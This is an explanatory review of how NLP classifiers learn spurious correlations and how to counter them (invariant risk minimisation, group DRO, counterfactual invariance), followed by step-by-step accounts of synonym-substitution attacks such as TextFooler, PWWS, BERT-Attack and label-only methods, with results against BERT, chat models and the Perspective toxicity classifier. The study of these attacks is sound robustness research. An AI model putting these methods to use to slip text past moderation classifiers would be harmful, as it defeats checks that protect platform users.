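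| Added training texts | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited by people | Sentence pairs, original | Sentence pairs, edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| CGG | 61.4 | 70.8 | 32.8 | 33.4 |
| iFlip, confidence feedback | 87.9 | 71.1 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| iFlip, influential words (gradient) | 93.1 | 90.1 | 39.4 | 36.0 |
| Human edits | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |

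On film reviews, the best model-written edits were nearly as effective for training as human ones. But BERT trained without any edits scored only 50.1% on edited reviews in this study, compared with 82.2% in Kaushik and colleagues' study, so it had much more room to improve.

On sentence pairs, the model-written edits left accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing, while human edits raised it to 57%. This may be partly because the program accepts an edit once the classifier's answer changes, even if the correct label stays the same. If the classifier relies on a spurious word, replacing that word is enough to change its answer, and the new text enters the training data with the wrong label.

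## Learning predictors that stay stable across environments

Most of the methods described so far need a person or a program to choose which words to delete, penalise or edit. Another approach needs only labelled texts from several sources. If a word's relationship with the label changes from one source to the next, the word is probably spurious. For example, the link between a director's name and praise depends on which films people were reviewing at the time, while "wonderful" expresses approval in both book and film reviews, and did so thirty years ago.

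An environment is a subset of data, such as one source or period, in which spurious correlations differ from those in other subsets. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) points out that text often comes already divided into environments such as encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles. Developers usually pool and shuffle these sources, but *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that shuffling discards information about which correlations are stable.

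Suppose that 90% of the reviews mentioning Spielberg are positive in one source and 60% in another, and that both sources have equally many such reviews. The pooled figure is 75%, and nothing in the pool shows that it comes from two very different numbers. Suppose also that 80% of the reviews containing "wonderful" are positive in both sources, with negation and sarcasm accounting for the rest. If a logistic regression considers one word at a time and a share *p* of the reviews with that word are positive, the best weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

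| Word | First source | Second source | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | 2.20 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| "wonderful" | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They split the classifier into a representation Φ, which turns a text into features, and a final classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. With *R^e* as the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is:

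minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment

A representation that contains only "wonderful" satisfies the condition, but one that includes Spielberg's name violates it, because the best weight for the name is 2.20 in one source and 0.41 in the other.

Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best final classifier for each environment every time Φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore replaces the condition with a penalty:

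Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the classifier's score directly, and *w* is a single number that multiplies every score. Fixing *w* at 1 does not restrict the classifier, since Φ can rescale the scores itself. The derivative measures whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in environment *e*. It is zero when their scale is already right for that environment.

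For a single word with weight *s*, the derivative is *s*(σ(*s*) − *p*), where σ is the logistic function. At the pooled weight of 1.10, σ(*s*) is 0.75, so the derivative for "Spielberg" is −0.165 in the first source and +0.165 in the second. These cancel, so ordinary training leaves the weight at 1.10. The penalty uses their squares, which do not cancel, so it lowers the weight to about 0.2 when *λ* is 10 and below 0.02 when *λ* is 100. "Wonderful" keeps its weight of 1.39 at any *λ* because both of its derivatives are zero.

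Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time in all three environments. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. The best possible classifier that ignored colour would have scored 75% on both.

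Theorists soon found that this success was fragile. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss stable relationships that the full objective would find. This can happen even on problems much like the original examples, and IRMv1 can then do worse than ordinary training. Small samples add to the problem. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a non-linear classifier can come extremely close to the optimum of the IRM objective and still rely on unstable features for most test inputs.

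### Training for the worst group

A more obvious method is to minimise the loss in whichever source is worst. In the Spielberg example, the second source has the higher loss whenever the name has a positive weight, so this method gives the name the second source's best weight, 0.41. This is better than 1.10, but it would still mislead the classifier in a third source where most Spielberg reviews are negative. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in general, training for the worst environment amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses, so it protects against mixtures of the training environments but not against anything beyond them.

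Dividing the texts differently solves this. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) assigns every training text to a group according to both its label and a suspect feature, then solves:

min_θ max_g (average loss on the training texts in group g)

The positive reviews that mention Spielberg have a loss of ln(1 + e^(−*s*)) and the negative ones ln(1 + e^*s*). Group DRO minimizes the larger loss, which is smallest at *s* = 0, so the name gets no weight however rare the negative reviews are. Developers must know the suspect feature in advance and record its value for every training text, so group DRO loses the main advantage of using environments. The classifier does not need the recorded values after training.

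It can also fail completely in a large network. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on 206,175 MNLI sentence pairs, divided into six groups by which of the three labels they had and whether they contained negation. The smallest group had 1,521 pairs, in which negation was present and the second sentence followed from the first. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

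| Training | Worst group, training pairs | Worst group, test pairs | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

BERT has enough parameters to fit nearly every training pair, including the rare ones. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, the worst-group loss can hardly fall further, and the two objectives favour the same model. That model may have memorised the rare pairs without learning anything that helps with new ones. Stopping training early prevents such a close fit, so the choice of objective matters again. A much stronger L2 penalty on the weights had the same benefit in two image tasks but did not help BERT on MNLI.

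Papers such as *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still use Group DRO as a standard comparison. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports a 2.5% improvement on CivilComments, where progress has been slow, from a penalty that suppresses spurious features in the model's internal representation.

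### How IRM performs on text

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) moved step by step from an artificial language task to a real one. Each example in the artificial task was a pair of one-letter "sentences", and the second followed from the first if the letters were the same. The researchers flipped some of the training labels and appended another letter that matched the label in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. When the appended letter always matched the wrong label, the model trained the ordinary way scored 0% and the model trained with IRM scored 100%.

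Next, they fine-tuned BERT on SNLI sentence pairs with an inserted marker that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Finally, they used two shortcuts already in the data: cues in the second sentence alone, such as negation, and word overlap between the two sentences. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give F1 scores that balance missed cases against false alarms.

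| Test pairs | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted marker matches the label in 80% of pairs | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Inserted marker never matches the label | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Second-sentence cues point to the correct label | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Second-sentence cues point to the wrong label | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap points to the correct label | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Word overlap points to the wrong label | 62.7 | 64.1 |

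A BERT model trained without the markers scored 88.9% on the pairs in the second row, so IRM recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. With natural shortcuts, IRM gained 2.5 and 1.5 points where the shortcut was misleading and lost more than twice as much in one case where the shortcut was helpful. The 1.5-point gain is also smaller than the 3.9-point standard deviation across training runs.

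One reason for the difference is that the artificial task made the shortcut more reliable than the real signal. The appended letter was right 85% of the time in training, while noisy labels limited the real rule to about 75%. On SNLI, BERT can classify about 90% of pairs without the marker, so ordinary training never relied on it entirely. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes a sentiment test, with punctuation marks as the shortcut, where the results also depended on label noise. IRMv1 came close to the best possible result when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but with clean labels it fell far behind a modified version of the method.

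Dranker and colleagues also had to build the environments. For the natural shortcuts, they trained a separate model on only the suspect features, sorted the sentence pairs by whether this model classified them correctly, and mixed the two groups in chosen proportions. This method requires someone to identify the shortcut first. On HANS, the test set in which word overlap misleads, IRM did worse than ordinary training even though its training environments were built around word overlap. IRM needed a large dataset with a strong and common shortcut, and with less data some runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy.

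The newest results are more favourable. In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues tested three ways in which a shortcut can arise:

- The label itself produces the feature, as when a program inserts a token that depends on the label.
- A hidden common cause affects both the feature and the label.
- The collection process keeps more of the texts in which the feature and the label agree.

They applied each shortcut to book reviews labelled by helpfulness, news articles labelled by topic and film plots labelled by genre. Each shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label in one training environment than in the other, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. On that test data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training,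 because the shortcut was still useful there.

These gains are far larger than those on SNLI, but the set-up was also easier for IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues froze a small relative of BERT and trained only a linear layer on top, which isolates the effect of the penalty but leaves out the complications of fine-tuning the whole network. The test also reversed the shortcut completely, which is the most damaging case for ordinary training. In further tests on actors' names and on links between gender and profession, IRM still reduced reliance on the shortcut, but *λ* needed careful tuning for features that carry meaning.

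Their review of earlier work suggests that IRM does best when researchers build environments to expose a particular shortcut. IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring differences between data sources. If a developer treats each website as an environment, the shortcut may be equally strong on all of them, in which case the IRM penalty does not discourage the classifier from using it.

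*Against All Likelihood* (2026) proposes extending the invariance principle to language model training. If the training texts state often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, ordinary training makes the model more likely to repeat the error. The paper argues that a true statement is one that holds across independent channels of information. The same limitation applies here, since a misconception common to all the channels would be just as stable as a fact.

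### Counterfactual invariance

When developers do know which attribute a classifier should ignore, they can aim for a stricter kind of stability within a single environment. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call the attribute *Z* and write *X*(*z*) for the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

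f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If *Z* is the genre of a film, for example, the predicted star rating must stay the same when a review of a romance is changed into a review of a horror film. Nobody observes both versions of a naturally occurring review, and a program cannot easily write the missing one. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence of invariance that can be tested on ordinary data. They found that this consequence depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

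Readers decide whether a review is helpful after reading it, so in this task the text causes the label. Suppose the classifier should ignore the review's sentiment, but sentiment and helpfulness share a hidden common cause, the type of product. Book reviewers are more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and people who buy books click "helpful" more often. An invariant classifier uses only the parts of the text that sentiment does not affect. In this causal structure, those parts are statistically independent of sentiment, so the classifier must predict "helpful" equally often for favourable and unfavourable reviews.

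A reviewer's star rating, by contrast, comes from an opinion that the reviewer then explains, so the label causes the text. If horror films get worse ratings than romances, an accurate classifier will predict low ratings more often for horror, even if it never uses the genre. So the predictions need to be independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating.

| | Text causes label | Label causes text |
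|---|---|---|
| Example | Helpfulness votes | Star ratings |
| Attribute to ignore | Sentiment | Genre |
| Condition | *f*(*X*) is independent of *Z* | *f*(*X*) is independent of *Z* given the label *Y* |
| Penalty | Marginal | Conditional |

The first column applies when a common cause produced the correlation. If the correlation is purely spurious and came from how the data was collected, the conditional version applies to that column too.

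Each condition leads to a penalty that developers add to the usual loss. The marginal penalty is the distance between the distributions of predictions for texts with *Z* = 0 and texts with *Z* = 1. The conditional penalty is the sum of these distances, calculated separately for each label. Veitch and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical.

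Choosing the wrong penalty can reduce accuracy. Suppose 30% of horror reviews and 70% of romance reviews are positive, with equal numbers of reviews in each genre. A perfect classifier has a conditional penalty of zero, but its rates of positive predictions differ by 40 points between the genres. To bring the marginal penalty to zero, it would have to predict "positive" equally often for both genres, and so misclassify at least 20% of the reviews.

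The experiments, all with BERT, support this. In one, the researchers attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the" in clothing reviews, so that the ending correlated with the star rating, and then swapped the endings in the test reviews. With the conditional penalty, which matches this task, the swap changed only 1.4% of predictions, with little loss of accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to produce stable probabilities severely reduced accuracy.

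They then used natural correlations with sentiment and tested the classifiers by swapping positive and negative adjectives. For helpfulness votes, the marginal penalty made predictions more stable. For a product-category label, which describes the product and so influences the text, the conditional penalty made predictions more stable, while the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps. In both cases, the penalty that made predictions more stable also gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed between training and test data. Without any penalty, the helpfulness classifier's accuracy fell below chance when the change was large.

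In MNLI, annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit an assigned label, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy slightly, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. They constrain the overall distribution of predictions, while the definition applies to every text. A classifier could raise the scores of some horror reviews because of their genre and lower the scores of others, leaving the distribution unchanged. It can also be hard to decide whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. As Eisenstein notes, a writer may have the label in mind while writing, but an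 annotator who assigns it later has only the text.

Invariance can also remove useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful as a result, but a helpfulness classifier that is invariant to sentiment cannot use the extra detail that enthusiasm produced. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier is optimal for the worst permissible change in the data only under further assumptions, including that the correlation is purely spurious. Joshi and colleagues object that purely spurious correlations are the less common kind in language tasks, because the label often depends on features such as negation.

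Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, applied the requirement to free-form answers. They found that standard reinforcement learning improved a language model's answers overall but widened the difference in quality between answers to prompts that differed only in race or gender. One cause was that the reward model, which scores answers during training, scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

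The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair by whether the demographic detail mattered to a correct answer. When it didn't matter, they penalised the model for a difference in average score between its answers to the two prompts. To stop the reward model's bias from distorting the comparison, one version of the method changed the demographic words in one set of answers and scored both sets under the same prompt. The training reduced the differences without lowering overall quality, and the model still adapted its answers when the detail was relevant.

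### Uninformative words and invariant predictors

Developers could instead balance the data until a word no longer predicts the label. Eisenstein's examples of "pizza" and "delicious", described earlier, show that this requirement differs from invariance. Whether a word predicts the label depends on how often it appears with each label, while invariance means that a predictor's output stays the same when somebody changes the word.

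Eisenstein's miniature grammar also helps explain when environments can separate causal from spurious words. It has equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and a parameter α sets how strongly topic goes with sentiment. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α)/2, so two sources with α at 0.8 and 0.2 have shares of 90% and 60%, as in the Spielberg reviews. Eisenstein expects α to vary because frequencies tend to change between sources, while word meanings are generally stable.

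The frequency of negation can change too, and then a causal word looks unstable. Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences without a negation ("was delicious") and β₋ the share of negative sentences without one ("was disappointing"). The share of "delicious" sentences that are positive is

β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

If both parameters are 0.9 in one source and 0.6 in another, the share is again 90% in the first and 60% in the second. A bag-of-words classifier trained with IRM would therefore reduce the weight of "delicious", as it did with "Spielberg". IRM can keep the word only if the representation distinguishes "was delicious" from "wasn't delicious", because each phrase means the same thing in both sources. An unstable correlation is evidence against a feature as the model represents it, and a better representation can make the same word useful again.

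### Synonym sets and environments

The set of acceptable synonyms for the words in a text resembles a set of environments. Replacing "film" with "movie" changes the wording but not the correct label, so a classifier that relies on stable features should give the same answer for every version. In Veitch and colleagues' terms, *Z* is the choice of synonym. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial examples, changes of source and dataset biases as three forms of the same problem, a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. But it also cites cases in which a method that helped with one form made another worse.

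The difference lies in who chooses. Environments are samples: a developer collects reviews from two websites, and nobody picks the website with the classifier's weaknesses in mind. An attacker examines one text at a time and picks the synonyms that do the most damage to that text. If *S*(*x*) is the set of permitted rewordings of text *x*, the two kinds of worst case are:

Worst environment: max_e average_x loss(x in environment e)

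Worst rewording: average_x max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} loss(x′)

In the earlier case, every review has 50 acceptable rewordings, one of which makes the classifier fail. We can number each review's rewordings from 1 to 50 so that the failing one is number 1 for a fiftieth of the reviews, number 2 for another fiftieth, and so on. If each environment consists of all the rewordings with a given number, the classifier has 98% accuracy in all 50 environments. An attacker who can choose a different number for each review can reduce its accuracy to zero.

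## How synonym-substitution attacks work

An attacker who can choose a different rewording for each text needs a rule for which rewordings are allowed and a way to find a harmful one. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give a definition that many papers share. Each word *x_i* has a synonym set Syn(*x_i*), which includes the word itself. The permitted set for a text *x* is

S(x) = {x′ : x′_i ∈ Syn(x_i) for every position i, and at most R words differ from x}

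The attacker searches *S*(*x*) for a text that the classifier gets wrong. Ye and colleagues mainly consider the hardest case, in which every word may change at once. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) also sets no limit on how many words may change. Other researchers do set a limit. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) let their program change at most 20% of the words in a film review.

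Suppose each word in a ten-word text has eight synonyms. Each position then has nine choices, counting the original word, so there are 9^10 possible texts, or about 3.5 billion. A classifier running at 1,000 texts per second would need about 40 days to process them all. If at most two words can change, the number falls to 1 + 10 × 8 + 45 × 64 = 2,961. But in a 200-word review, up to two changes allow about 1.3 million texts, and up to three allow about 674 million.

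Checking every text is therefore practical only when the cap is very small. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) needed to change 4.5 words on average to fool BERT on full film reviews. To find such changes, attackers use feedback from the classifier, which in most well-known attacks is the probability it assigns to each label.

### Where the synonyms come from

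The PWWS attack, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words grouped by meaning. It does not check which sense of a word the text uses, and a listed synonym can also express a different attitude. In one favourable review, PWWS replaced "funny" with "laughable" in "this movie was funny as hell", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. "Laughable" is usually an insult, though the review still ended with "highly recommended".

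PWWS handles names separately, replacing a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another. It picks the most frequent name that never appears in texts with the correct label. This targets spurious words directly. If a director's name appears only in negative reviews, PWWS can put it into a positive one, which changes the facts in the review but not the opinion.

Another source of candidate substitutes is a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. "Good" and "bad" often appear in similar contexts, so an ordinary embedding may place them close together. Counter-fitting adjusts the numbers to bring synonyms closer and move antonyms apart. TextFooler, the attack program that Jin and colleagues used against BERT, takes up to 50 of the words nearest to the one being replaced in a counter-fitted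 embedding.

Such an embedding gives each word only one list of numbers, whatever the word's sense in the sentence. TextFooler therefore changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". To limit these errors, TextFooler keeps only candidates with the same part of speech and uses a separate model to check that the whole sentence stays similar. Without the sentence check, it changed "faces are very expressive" to "faces are very diction". With the check, it chose "affective", which is still a poor substitute.

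Words can also be close in an embedding without being interchangeable. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) found attacks that replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday" and "Melbourne" with other Australian cities.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacement words that fit the context. It leaves the original word visible because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. BERT also does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes antonyms using a dictionary. The remaining errors tend to be fluent but change the meaning, as when the attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". BAE, a similar attack that does mask the word, changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" to "a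 short, naturally dramatic piece" in an example from Singh and colleagues.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler uses a greedy search. It makes the most damaging replacement it can find for one word, then moves on to the next without revisiting earlier replacements.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the answer, add the rise in the new label's probability to the score.
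2. Sort the words by this score and drop function words such as "the".
3. For the highest-ranked word, try every candidate that passes the filters.
4. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and repeat step 3 with the next word.

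Consider the positive review "The Spielberg film is long but wonderful" and the invented bag-of-words classifier that gives "wonderful" a weight of 2.0 and "Spielberg" 1.2. Suppose "long" has a weight of −0.8 and the other words have weights of zero. The sum is 2.4, so the classifier gives the review a 92% probability of being positive. Step 1 produces these scores:

| Deleted word | Sum | Probability of positive | Fall in percentage points |
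|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.4 | 60% | 32 |
| "Spielberg" | 1.2 | 77% | 15 |
| "film" | 2.4 | 92% | 0 |
| "long" | 3.2 | 96% | −4 |

TextFooler starts with "wonderful". Suppose "fantastic" has a weight of 1.6 and "marvellous" a weight of zero. The probability of a positive label is then 88% with "fantastic" and 60% with "marvellous". Neither changes the label, so the program keeps "marvellous", which gives the lower probability. It tries "Spielberg" next, but suppose the embedding has no word close enough, so it moves on to "film". "Movie", with a weight of 0.1, would raise the probability to 62%, but "flick", with a weight of −0.6, lowers it to 45%. The program stops with "The Spielberg flick is long but marvellous", which the classifier labels negative.

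The replacement that changed the classifier's prediction was for a word with a score of zero. Deleting a word measures how much the classifier relies on it, but not how much replacing it with a synonym can affect the prediction.

If each word in a ten-word text has eight synonyms, this search needs at most 91 queries to the classifier: one for the original text, ten for deletions and 80 for replacements. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries to attack BERT on film-review sentences of about 20 words, and 1,134 on full reviews of about 215 words.

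### PWWS, genetic search and BERT-Attack

PWWS takes the damage done by synonyms into account when it ranks words. It first finds the best replacement for every word, which lowers the correct label's probability by Δ*P_i*. It then measures the word's saliency *S_i*, the fall in probability when an unknown word takes its place, and ranks the words by

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. In the Spielberg review, these weights are 0.18 for "wonderful" and 0.15 for "Spielberg". Replacing "wonderful" with "marvellous" lowers the probability by 32 points. Suppose PWWS selects "Seagal" to replace "Spielberg", and "Seagal" has a weight of −1.5 in the classifier. This replacement lowers the probability by 49 points, so "Spielberg" has a higher score than "wonderful", 7.6 against 5.8. PWWS replaces "Spielberg" first and then stops,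 because "The Seagal film is long but wonderful" has only a 43% probability of being positive. Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so the softmax weights usually vary little and the order of replacement depends mostly on Δ*P*.

Both programs can miss replacements that work only in combination. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps many partly altered texts and combines them. It starts with 60 altered copies of a text. To alter a copy, it chooses a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and finds the eight nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding. A language model selects the four that fit the context best, and the algorithm uses the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.

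If no copy fools the classifier, the program keeps the best one and creates 59 new ones. To make each new copy, it picks two copies from the previous round, favouring those closer to fooling the classifier, takes each word at random from one or the other, and makes one more replacement. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Against an older neural network trained on film reviews, the genetic search succeeded on 97% of the texts, compared with 52% for a greedy search using the same kind of replacement. In one negative review, it changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" in three places, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters".

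BERT-Attack returns to greedy search. It ranks words by how much masking them lowers the correct label's score, then tries BERT's suggested replacements. BERT generates these for all positions in one pass, so the attack doesn't need another model to check every altered text. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for three attacks on fine-tuned BERT. Accuracy is in per cent, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

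| Attack | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
| Genetic search | 31.0 (6,137) | 45.7 (6,493) | 51.0 (3,495) |
| TextFooler | 6.6 (743) | 13.6 (1,134) | 12.5 (357) |
| BERT-Attack | 5.1 (273) | 11.4 (454) | 10.6 (213) |

BERT-Attack also changed the fewest words, 4.4% in film reviews compared with TextFooler's 6.1%. The genetic search did worst, but it had fewer words to choose from, because it considers eight neighbours where TextFooler considers 50, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the language-model filter removes about 65% of candidates on average. The genetic search's film-review result also comes from only 50 texts. Because the attacks use different synonym rules, their figures do not show which search is better.

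In June 2026, Singh and colleagues presented GAversary, a genetic attack. They built it in *TextAttack* (2020), a public toolkit that includes many earlier attacks. GAversary stores only the list of changes, chooses words uniformly at random, and looks for replacements that fit up to four words on either side. It uses the classifier's scores but has no filter for part of speech or sentence similarity. The researchers compared classifier accuracy under GAversary with accuracy under BAE and under A2T, which takes synonyms from a counter-fitted embedding.

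| Texts and classifier | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, convolutional network | 76.8 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 5.8 |
| Film-review sentences, BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | 36.5 | 19.5 |
| News topics, convolutional network | 91.6 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 56.9 |
| News topics, BERT | 95.1 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

GAversary reduced accuracy the most in every case, but it changed 21% of the words when attacking BERT on film reviews, while BAE changed 14% and A2T 12%. The study did not include TextFooler, which had already lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on film-review sentences in 2019 with 17% of the words changed. The two BERT models were trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that GAversary is a stronger attack than TextFooler. Singh and colleagues did not test any large language models.

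### Attacks that use only the label

Many public services return a label without probabilities. Deleting one word usually leaves the label unchanged, so an attacker cannot rank the words as TextFooler does. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) solves this by starting from a text that already fools the classifier. The program selects 30% of the positions at random and replaces those words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that make the text most similar to the original. Finally, it uses a genetic search to improve the remaining substitutions.

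Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, aimed to do this with few queries, since services charge for them and a flood of similar texts can expose the attacker. Their July 2026 method uses the same random start, then repeats these steps:

1. Choose one of the changed positions at random and propose another synonym for it.
2. Score the proposed text without querying the classifier. The score is higher if changes at that position have often fooled the classifier earlier in the same attack. It also rewards similarity to the original, fewer changed words, correct grammar and fluency.
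3. Accept or reject the proposal at random, with better scores making acceptance more likely. Only an accepted proposal costs a query.
4. If the new text fools the classifier, restore more original words where possible.

The record of past successes gradually replaces TextFooler's ranking. The program sometimes accepts a worse text and can return to any position it has changed, so it is less likely to get stuck because of an early choice.

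With 50 queries per text, LBA and the four other label-only attacks in the comparison each fooled BERT on 90.7% of film-review sentences. All five used the same random start, so this figure reflects the start rather than LBA's search. LBA's advantage was that it changed fewer words, 14.0% compared with between 21.6% and 31.0% for the other methods.

TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of the sentences with the same number of queries, even though it received probabilities. It uses about 20 queries to rank the words in a typical sentence before it tries any replacement. With 150 queries, it succeeded on 73.2%. Trying random synonyms can therefore find an error with fewer queries than ranking the words first, but it may damage the text. When LBA had 100 queries, volunteers gave only 70.4% of its altered film-review sentences the original label, so some of its successes may have changed the correct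 label.

An attacker can also search without querying the target. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attacks a group of stand-in models, varying each model's influence between runs to produce different results. The program first replaces more words than the limit allows, then restores the original words where the replacements contribute least. It submits only the most promising texts to the real target. Texts that fool one model do not always fool another. When Jin and colleagues gave two older neural networks full film reviews that had fooled BERT, the networks classified 84% and 85% of them correctly.

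### Large language models as classifiers

Guo and colleagues also attacked three chat models, using 500 texts from each of two review datasets. They allowed 50 queries for each film-review sentence and 200 for each of the longer Yelp reviews. Because they report success rates but not the chat models' clean accuracy, the table gives the highest accuracy under attack consistent with each success rate. All figures are percentages.

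| Classifier | Success, film sentences | Highest possible accuracy | Success, Yelp reviews | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 | 9.3 | 97.1 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96.6 | 3.4 | 74.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 89.6 | 10.4 | 63.1 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 28.3 | 50.7 | 49.3 |

For example, if GPT-4o mini classified 90% of the film-review sentences correctly before the attack, it would classify about 25% correctly afterwards. On Yelp reviews, all three chat models were clearly harder to fool than BERT. LBA also had to change more of the words when attacking them (22.3% for GPT-4o mini, compared with 8.2% for BERT).

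*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested another label-only attack on Gemma 3 and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, using up to 100 queries per text. Models that classified from an instruction alone were highly vulnerable, while fine-tuning made a model more robust. Commercial classifiers are also vulnerable. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports success rates of 84% for PWWS and 88% for TextFooler against the toxicity classifier Perspective.

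These language models are all small or old by the standards of December 2026. The results show that a model can follow instructions and still be vulnerable to synonym substitution, but they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a leading model would lose.

### Which words the attacks replace

Ranking by deletion orders words by how much the classifier relies on them, whether they are causal or spurious. In the Spielberg review, "wonderful" comes first because it has the largest weight. If the director's name had a weight of 2.5, it would come first instead. The ranking uses only the classifier's output, which doesn't show why a word predicts the label.

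Liang and colleagues give an example in which both types appear together. Their program searches for a small set of words that keeps the classifier's answer stable when other words change, then replaces the words in that set. In the film-review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first selected "great", which expresses approval. Keeping "great" unchanged was not enough to keep the answer stable, so the program added "character", which only names part of a film.

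The ranking affects accuracy more when the attacker may change fewer words. When Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order but kept the share of changed words the same, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. Ren and colleagues set no such limit. Against a convolutional network on full film reviews, replacing words in reading order with their most damaging synonyms lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 10.0%, while PWWS, which ranks the words first, lowered it to 5.5%. The ranking had a larger effect on the share of words changed, reducing it from 15.1% to 3.8%.

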